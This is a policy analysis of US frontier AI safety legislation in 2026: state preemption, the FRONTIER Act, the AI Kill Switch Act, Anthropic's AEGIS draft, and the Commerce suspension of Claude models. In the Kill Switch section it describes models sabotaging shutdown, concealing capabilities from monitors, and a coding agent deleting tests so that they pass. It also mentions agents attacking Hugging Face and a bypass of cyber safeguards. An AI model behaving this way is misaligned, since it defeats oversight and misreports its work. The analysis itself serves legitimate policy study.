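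Supporters of preemption often point to the number of state laws. CCIA, a trade association that lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, counted 131 enacted in 40 states in 2025. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) gives about 100 measures in 38 states, and the Transparency Coalition, which favours AI regulation, found just over 70. The totals differ partly because people disagree about what counts as an AI law. Many of these laws deal with deepfakes, chatbots or health insurance. On frontier safety, there are so far mainly three statutes, largely copied from one another. The industry's worry about differing state rules is more reasonable as a prediction, since other states could write different laws.

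The states' best argument is that nobody else has acted. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, an essay on the New York State Senate's website, argues that the real alternative to a patchwork is "essentially zero enduring federal AI law". It adds that China has been catching up with the United States despite having more national AI regulation. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for mandatory safety testing and incident reporting, and for a ban on preemption, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

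Most people on both sides say they want a federal standard, but they disagree about whether to preempt state laws before adopting one. Preempting first would remove much of the industry's reason to bargain and accept real federal duties, because companies would already have relief from state law and could tolerate a deadlock in Congress. This is a strong objection to even a temporary moratorium on state laws, but a much weaker one to a federal law that replaces state duties with equally demanding ones.

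### The $600 billion estimate

The most specific claim about what state laws cost comes from CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener. He estimated that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035, with $39 billion from cheaper government contracts and $561 billion from higher tax revenue.

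For the smaller figure, Wagener assumed that the government would spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. He used the 15 percent productivity gain for workers who use AI from CCIA's own research, and assumed that uniform rules would raise AI use among contractors by 20 percent. He multiplied the two percentages to get a 3 percent gain, then took 3 percent of $1.3 trillion. He gives no evidence for the 20 percent, and the multiplication works only if he means 20 percentage points. If half of the workers already used AI and that share rose by a fifth, to 60 percent, the gain would be 1.5 percent and the saving about $20 billion.

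The larger figure has a more serious flaw, because it attributes AI's entire projected effect on output to preemption. In his table, Wagener used a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI would raise US output by 1.5 percent by 2035. He added that gain to the official baseline year by year, reaching $659 billion in 2035, and assumed that 17.3 percent of the extra output would go to the Treasury. But the 1.5 percent is the projected effect of AI as a whole, as Knowledge at Wharton makes clear, so attributing all of it to preemption would be right only if state laws would otherwise wipe out the entire gain.

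If preemption accounted for a tenth of AI's effect, the tax revenue would be $56 billion over ten years. Nobody appears to have good evidence for a tenth either, but the calculation shows that Wagener's estimate depends completely on the share he attributes to preemption. He called the estimate conservative because Penn Wharton's forecast was the lowest of the four he considered, but a low forecast of AI's effect doesn't show how much of that effect state laws would prevent.

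Repeating the exercise now would also require adjusting for the baseline. Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget* (2026) notes that the Congressional Budget Office's February 2026 outlook already includes some faster productivity growth from AI, so adding the full 1.5 percent to it would count part of the gain twice.

Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had estimated the benefit at up to $269 billion. He had assumed a larger productivity gain for contractors than in the November version, and a flat $120 billion of extra output each year rather than an amount that builds up. Neither estimate accounts for harm that state laws might prevent or separates frontier safety laws from other state AI laws, so both are of little use in deciding whether to preempt SB 53.

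### A floor and a ceiling

A federal floor would leave stricter state rules standing, while a ceiling would usually remove every state rule on the subject. New York, for example, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident. If Congress gave large developers seven days to report the same incidents to a federal office, a developer that waited until the sixth day to report would still violate New York's rule under a floor, but a ceiling would usually remove that rule.

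Under a ceiling, the developer would have broken no law. New York could not enforce its deadline or require a report, and its officials might learn of the incident only if the federal office told them. California's 15-day rule would no longer apply either. Under a floor, New York's rule would still apply, so the developer would be three days late there and could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. The federal rule would replace California's, which is weaker. The industry dislikes a floor mainly because the strictest state would still set the standard in practice, with companies preparing to report everywhere within 72 hours.

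The wording matters even more on subjects the federal law doesn't address. If Congress passed a law that didn't mention audits, Illinois's yearly audit requirement would survive under a floor or under a ceiling limited to incident reports. A ceiling covering frontier safety in general would eliminate the requirement without replacing it. The 2025 moratorium would have done the same to almost every state AI rule it covered.

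A federal floor can also be hard to apply, because it isn't always obvious whether the state or federal rule is stricter. For example, a state might require reports within 72 hours but only after someone had been hurt, while federal law allowed seven days but also covered the theft of model weights. Courts might strike down the state's deadline if they compared the two laws as a whole, but the developer would have to meet both laws if courts compared each duty separately. Congress would need to settle this in the text. The question matters now because a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the leading House bill, has proposed turning its preemption clause into a floor.

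## The FRONTIER Act and its rivals in Congress

The leading bill on frontier AI safety in Congress is H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It contains most of what California, New York and Illinois require of developers. It adds licensed verifiers for the biggest companies and lets the federal government suspend a model. It also bars the states from imposing certain duties. By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the part about the states, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes.

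### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the state laws. It sorts developers into three tiers by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months, including their affiliates'. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties the tier adds |
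|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Transparency report for each new model; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Safety framework; yearly compliance audit; registration; summaries of risks from internal use every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

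A company must meet both conditions to enter a tier. One that had spent $12 billion on AI but earned only $3 billion would need an auditor each year but no IVO. The Commerce Secretary would appoint a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to run the system, who could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

Developers in every tier would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. This matches New York's deadline, but the bill makes many more events reportable. Any unauthorised access to a model's weights would count, as would any loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm. The bill does not define "loss of control", so developers would have to decide whether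 an agent that briefly ignored its instructions was out of control or merely faulty.

### Frameworks, audits and fines

The safety framework covers much the same topics as California's. The main difference is that the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks and then review them every year. This could fix the central weakness of SB 53, which lets a company protect itself by promising little.

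The bill leaves some doubt about whether its minimum requirements for frameworks are binding. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that frameworks must meet them, but the section that creates the duty to have a framework, and sets the fine for breaking it, doesn't mention them. A court would probably treat the requirements as binding anyway, because they would otherwise have little purpose, but an extra sentence in the bill would remove the doubt.

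The yearly audit closely follows Illinois's, but the bill is inconsistent about what federal officials may see. One clause gives the Under Secretary and the attorney general the auditor's report with the company's redactions. Another requires a developer that redacts anything it publishes under the same section to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) called the bill "the strongest federal proposal to date" but wanted Congress to clarify some of the auditing provisions. The conflict over redactions would be a good one for Congress to resolve first.

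Fines for breaking these duties could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a large developer that went a year without a framework could owe $365 million. SB 53 does not specify whether each day counts separately. The federal fines would also apply to the smallest tier, whereas the three states reserve their main penalties for large developers. The US attorney general could sue for the fines and for a court order. A state attorney general who had signed up to receive the federal reports could do the same, unless the federal government was already pursuing that violation.

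### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The IVO would judge whether a very large developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The bill would therefore give verifiers a legal standard to apply, which California's SB 813 does not.

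The standard is less demanding than it sounds. Suppose a new model is expected to bring $20 billion of benefits in a year, with a 1 percent chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people. The expected loss is 100 lives. At $13 million a life, roughly the value the US Department of Transportation uses to assess safety rules, that loss comes to $1.3 billion. The benefits are about 15 times as large, so on this arithmetic the precautions are acceptable.

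Now suppose the company could halve the risk for $50 million. The bill's test would not require it to do so, because the model already passes. Negligence law probably would, because its test is whether a further precaution is worth its cost, and this one would avoid $650 million of expected loss. The bill lets a developer leave more danger in place the more valuable its model is, even when removing the danger would cost little.

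An IVO need not reduce everything to dollars, and the definition lets it give extra weight to the largest disasters. Weighing benefits is also reasonable, because a rule that ignored them could keep a model that would save many lives off the market over a tiny risk. But the bill doesn't specify whose benefits count. Customers and shareholders would receive much of the gain, while the victims of a catastrophe might have had nothing to do with the model. The developer would also supply most of the benefit forecasts, and an IVO chosen for its knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks may be poorly equipped to challenge them. Requiring developers to take any precaution that is clearly worth its cost, in addition to passing the overall test, would remove much of the problem.

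Fathom (2026), the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, praised the federal bill for setting one public standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". Fathom's summary leaves out benefits, which are the other half of the bill's legal test.

The reporting rules are stronger than California's. An IVO must send an assessment to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so it could not report a serious danger to the company alone. The company has 14 days to explain how it will respond. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that response is adequate, and the company must forward the opinion to the Under Secretary. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must report that within seven days.

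An IVO could lose its licence if models it verified turn out to fall short of the standard, unless it had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice. Victims of a catastrophe could hardly ever sue it, because they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. The threat of losing its licence would therefore be the main legal check on a careless IVO.

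The larger gap appears when a company disagrees with a careful IVO. The company must answer the IVO's recommendations, but the bill sets no penalty for rejecting them. The IVO must refer the case to the Commerce Secretary only if it decides that a model falls short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It has 72 hours to do so, and the Secretary may then issue an emergency order. Short of such an emergency, the government can demand more assessments but cannot order the company to fix anything. For this reason, Fathom asked for "a fuller range of tools to act upstream".

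### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk need only be a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Under a literal reading, a model that could help an attacker today poses a present risk even if nobody is planning an attack. A court might apply something closer to the usual meaning of "imminent", but a company could have to wait some time for that ruling.

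The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination and last up to 45 days. The company would normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent to wait. Within ten days of receiving the order, the company could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. The Secretary would have 30 days to decide. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal.

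For example, the Secretary might serve a provisional order on 1 March 2028, and the company might request a hearing on 11 March. The decision would be due by 10 April. If the Secretary took until then to decide, the provisional order would expire on 15 April unless a final order replaced it first. A final order issued on 12 April would run until 11 July.

No court could review the facts behind the provisional order during those first weeks, though the company could challenge the law itself as unconstitutional. The federal district court in Washington could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, and the order would remain in force during the case unless the court suspended it. California's proposal of November 2026 would let a developer go to court immediately. The federal version guards against a judge restoring a dangerous model before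 the evidence is ready, but a company could lose its main product for six weeks with no review of the facts except by the department that stopped it. A right to a quick court hearing, with the order in force until the judge ruled, would meet most of that objection without restoring access to the model in the meantime.

The same section would also limit the government, because it would be the only means by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. LawAI, a legal think tank, argues in a commentary that the government's existing powers were not designed for frontier AI and give the affected company no due process. The bill would give companies a hearing, a deadline and eventually review by a judge, though officials could still act on other grounds, such as export control.

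Breaking an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted together with them. Someone who had independently downloaded an open-weight model could apparently keep running it.

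### From the June draft to the July bill

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months trying to find a Democrat who would support a bill that preempted state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to join him.

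The draft covered more than safety. It would have established CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, in law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would also have extended until 2035 a law on sharing information about cyber threats.

Most of the opposition concerned its treatment of the states. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the draft would have preempted state laws on how companies build AI models, with the ban expiring after three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still have regulated how people use AI. Besides the frontier safety laws, Trahan's office named two Californian targets that are not mainly about catastrophes. Under AB 2013, developers must describe in outline the data they trained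 a model on. The other target was part of SB 942, a law on watermarks for AI-generated content.

On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze, warning that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast. Their fear was reasonable, because the line between developing a model and using it is hard to draw. If a state forbade chatbots to encourage self-harm, a company might have to retrain its model to comply, and could then argue that the state was regulating development. In the House, the co-chairs of the Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, including the California Democrat Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", as Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* reported. The White House, by contrast, was sceptical of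 any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its authors split it up. In July the Science Committee approved eleven bills containing most of the package, and the safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act. The new bill cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. It also created a public federal registry of large developers and required a yearly government report on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry.

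The July bill has no three-year freeze. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- publishing or disclosing information about catastrophic risk;
- outside audits and verification;
- incident reporting.

This ban is narrower than the freeze but has no end date. California's rules on training data and watermarks would probably survive it. The sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. But a state could argue that a duty already in force when Congress acts is not "new", the word the clause uses, and the summary does not bind a court. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, gives the purpose as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules.

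The changes won over some critics, including the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which endorsed the bill after criticising the draft. Trahan said in a release published by Capitol Releases that her team had worked with such critics to address their concerns. But the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. California's and Illinois's protections for safety staff would probably remain, because employment protection is not one of the three areas, but employees in other states would gain no protection from the bill.

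AVERI also asked Congress to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready. The bill's ban on state duties would apply as soon as the bill became law, but the federal duties would start later. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary would have until 28 August to set up a system for receiving incident reports. Large developers would not need a federal framework or audit until 1 March 2028, and very large ones would not need an IVO until a year after the first suitable licence. For up to a year, companies could be free of both the state framework rules and the federal ones. Adding a sentence to delay preemption until each federal duty began would close this gap with almost no extra burden on the industry.

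The bill's choice of three areas might also push states that want to act on catastrophic risk toward harsher laws, because it would remove their mildest options. The bill would stop a state from requiring a safety plan, an audit or an incident report. It would not expressly stop a state from banning the release of unreasonably dangerous models, as New York's original RAISE bill did, or from ordering a shutdown, as California's November report proposes. A company could still argue that such a law conflicted with the federal system as a whole.

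### Trahan's November revision

On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would replace the ban on state duties with a federal floor, leaving more protective state laws in force. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would also widen incident reporting. Companies would face new disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to design its own successors. California's report, released a day before Trahan's summary, also called for disclosure on that subject. The revision's wording will determine whether officials can order a company to correct a weakness before it becomes an emergency, as Fathom wanted.

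A federal floor would make less difference to existing state laws than to future ones. The July bill is stricter than SB 53 on audits and on the events that developers must report, and its reporting deadline matches New York's. But California is considering a 48-hour deadline and a plan for licensed organizations to test models against state standards. The July bill would forbid both, while a floor would allow them.

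The change addresses the objections of some state officials and civil liberties groups that had opposed preemption. At a debate on 1 December, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them in national law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Courts could then resolve any direct conflict between state and federal requirements as they normally do.

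Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, replied that the industry wanted "a harmonized national approach". He cited the conflict between laws that require websites to verify users' ages and laws that limit the personal data websites may keep. That conflict is real, but the three states' frontier safety laws have not produced a similar one. His concern that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most is also a weak objection to a bill that covers only companies training models with more than 10^26 operations.

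Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose AI bill failed after the White House opposed it, took a position between the two. He opposed broad preemption and said of a three-year limit on state laws that "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he thought the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states kept control of matters such as fraud and children's safety online. The July bill divides responsibility in roughly this way. But no federal law is in place yet, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill, which would require safety protocols and incident reports.

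Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the end of November, understandably, since a single national standard was one of his main reasons for writing the bill. Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him.

### Other proposals

In November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of a SAFE AI Act. The outline imposes no duties and can't be compared with H.R. 9925 until a bill defines who is covered, who enforces it and what happens to state law. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has a separate proposal with the same name. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes Warner's version as a process led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology for testing and verifying AI models, with a ban on software designed to bypass AI safety controls.

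A Senate draft linked to John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz appears to have no public text, so its likely effect on state laws is unknown. Senator Maria Cantwell has published a framework that would make developers promptly report loss of control over autonomous agents, dangerous cyber capabilities, failed safeguards and unsafe recursive self-improvement. Its incident reporting rules are similar to the FRONTIER Act's, but because it also covers dangerous capabilities, developers would have to report some models that had not yet been involved in an incident.

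Other bills would let people sue. Trahan's CLAIM Act, and the AI Agent Accountability Act from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, would make the operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. The FRONTIER Act gives victims no right to sue developers, so it could work alongside these bills.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 in California, will join the House in January. He has proposed federal safety requirements with independently verified standards, fines and whistleblower protection. The whistleblower protection would fill the gap that Americans for Responsible Innovation found in the July bill.

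### Prospects in the new Congress

In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a December vote on a package combining it with the other bills. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The elections of November 2026 gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the next House and 56 to 44 in the next Senate. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The poll shows public interest in AI, but it is weak evidence that voters want safety frameworks or IVOs, because many of those who said so may have been thinking about electricity bills.

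Democrats could pass a bill through the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so even if all 56 Democrats voted together, they would need four Republicans. Hawley's work with Murphy suggests that some Republican senators will support binding rules on AI, so four votes look possible even for a bill with a federal floor.

A presidential veto would be a much bigger obstacle. Overriding one takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The Senate could weaken the filibuster by changing its own rules, but it cannot change the veto threshold. Trump has asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard that overrides state laws. The July bill would give him some of what he wants in exchange for stricter duties on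 developers, while a federal floor would impose those duties with much less relief from state laws.

Trahan therefore has a difficult choice, because the federal floor makes her bill more attractive to Democrats and state officials but gives up what brought Obernolte into the negotiations. A possible compromise would apply a ceiling only where a federal duty was already in force and at least as strict as the strongest state law on the same subject. Companies would then have one rule for reporting incidents, for example, and no state would lose protection on the day Congress acted. The bill would also have to specify how the ceiling would change when a state later found a better rule, and the two sides may still be far apart on that point.

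Democrats will also have to decide which committee handles the issue. The House sent the July bill to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, said in October that he had not ruled out a special panel on AI. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against the idea to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December he lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

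More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, co-led by Beyer, to help write and promote legislation. A caucus can build support across committees but can't send a bill to the floor.

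## Government power to halt a model

The federal government has taken a frontier model off the market once, without any of the emergency powers that Congress and California have since considered. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone, and the restrictions lasted 18 days. Two later proposals would write a power to halt models into law. The AI Kill Switch Act would give that power to the Department of Homeland Security, while Anthropic's draft bill, the AEGIS Act, would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to halt a model.

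### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public that week with extra safeguards, and offered Mythos 5, which lacks some of them, to a limited group of customers.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Aydoğan Ağlarcı's *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (2026). It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. In practice this came close to a general shutdown, because an AI company often doesn't know its users' nationality and many requests arrive through other companies' software. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that a firm's internal tools could automatically pass a foreign employee's request to the model. The article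 also described the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

Officials believed that someone had found a way around the safeguards that limit Fable's help with certain cybersecurity tasks. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #173*, Amazon had told the administration about the problem, and officials complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not take it seriously enough when they called him. They said Fable could return once Anthropic fixed the problem. Anthropic replied that it had received only a verbal account of one narrow method. It said the flaws officials had shown it were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass.

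If Anthropic was right about the other models, the order did little for security, because an attacker could have switched to one of them right away. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making that claim, and officials may have had information they did not share. Outsiders could do little to check either account, because Commerce had sent its letter in confidence and, according to Anthropic, the letter did not explain the security concern in detail.

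Bloomberg published the letter four days later, and lawyers soon questioned its legal basis. The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets Commerce tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Commerce cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from countries including Russia, China and Venezuela. Yet the order covered a Canadian accountant as well as a Russian intelligence officer, and Commerce identified no military-intelligence use.

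A more basic question was whether using a model counts as an export. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the model's weights or source code. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to a technology did not by itself count as a release.

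The government would probably reply that foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with compiled software. An engineer can, with much work, reconstruct source code from a compiled program, but the rules do not treat sharing that program with a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is persuasive, and if it holds, Commerce had no authority to cut off foreign users inside the country. Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, but Commerce ended the restrictions a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

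More than 100 American institutions regained access to Mythos before the restrictions ended, according to thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter dated 30 June that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Access began to return the next day.

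Even some opponents of Anthropic's views on regulation disliked the process. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that the government should not hang "a Sword of Damocles over every lab's head". R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* reported that they expected further unexplained orders to make companies delay new models. A company can prepare for a strict rule if it knows what it is, but Commerce had given the industry no test for models to pass.

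### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps, but the government could not take them itself. The bill covers systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

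The Secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
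- The developer or operator loses control, which the bill defines as the model pursuing a goal that they did not intend.

Only the third kind requires any harm. The fourth is so broad that it could cover ordinary faults. For example, a coding agent told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests instead, and a large developer's customers probably encounter this kind of fault every day. The Secretary could therefore find a covered incident at almost any large developer. The main limit would be the requirement that an order be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

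The trigger is narrow in that the incident must already have happened. Strong evidence that someone was about to use a model in an attack would not be enough by itself. The exclusion for testing might also keep the bill from covering the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began during an internal evaluation with a model that OpenAI had not released.

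An order would have no expiry date. The company would have two days after it was issued to ask for reconsideration. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill does not say how much evidence the Secretary needs or how closely the court should review the order. Courts usually uphold an agency's decision unless it was arbitrary or had too little evidence behind it.

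Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day, and other violations could cost $2 million a day. The smallest company the bill covers would earn about $1.4 million a day from its model, so defying an order would cost it far more than obeying.

The bill also gives officials some power over individual users. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identified as posing a risk of a covered incident, a violation of law or a violation of the company's terms of service. An emergency order could include such a suspension, which would have to be proportionate to the incident, but the bill doesn't require the user to have been involved in the incident. A sensible amendment would limit these suspensions to accounts connected with the incident.

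In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Thierer said the power was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency. The bill's broad trigger supports his worry about misuse. He also feared "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies would meet the government's standard and then stop competing to be safer. That fear is less convincing here because the bill regulates little besides shutdown and incident reports, so companies could still compete on safety in plenty of other ways.

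The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu, elected House Democratic caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January.

### Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act

On 10 June, two days before the government restricted its models, Anthropic published a framework that asked Congress to give the government legal authority to block or delay dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026). The company later turned the framework into a draft bill and shared it with a few congressional offices. Politico revealed the draft on 16 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

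Under the draft, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly assess each large developer and its models. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. Commerce could then ask a federal district judge in Washington to suspend the model, but could not order the suspension itself.

Under the draft, the government could halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the risk must come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or the developer losing control of the model. SB 53 applies the same figures to a wider range of weapons, but mainly to decide what a company must assess and report. A shutdown is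 much more drastic, so it makes sense to require more before ordering one, but the draft sets its test very high.

thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, who called the draft's standard for suspending a model "an absurdly high bar". Commerce would have to make a detailed finding that no alternative to suspension would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would give that finding no deference. The judge would also have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, but not the harm of leaving the model running. Calvin also objected that the draft appeared to stop states from suspending models themselves. He concluded that the public would be less protected than under existing law.

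Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) thought the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gave officials less power to write rules and to halt a model in an emergency. He acknowledged a good reason for limiting those powers, which are the ones a president hostile to a particular company could most easily abuse.

Bullock was more critical of the evaluators. The draft does not require the government to license them, and developers could choose and pay their own, so he expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome assessments. This would also affect the shutdown power, because Commerce would probably rely on the evaluator's report to make its case for a shutdown, and a lenient evaluator might never report the evidence it needs.

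*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes at length a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said Anthropic wanted a court to act quickly in an emergency, as courts can with urgent workplace dangers. He wrote that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, but that a test too strict for officials to meet in a real emergency would be a mistake. He also defended some of the draft's additions, including a court's power to halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model.

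Cimino offered to reconsider the damage threshold, which he said came directly from California law. Anthropic also planned to make clear that states could still regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model, and was looking for ways to stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator. These changes would be useful, but Cimino did not say whether a judge should also weigh the harm of leaving the model running. Requiring this would not weaken the protection against abuse, because Commerce would still have to persuade the judge.

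Workplace safety law shows that going through a court need not be slow. The Labor Secretary can ask a federal judge to stop imminently dangerous work, and the judge can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. thezvi objected that workplace dangers are ordinary, while mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. That is a good reason to require less proof at the start, but not to leave out the judge. Under Anthropic's draft, the delay would come more from Commerce having to rule out every alternative first than from the judge.

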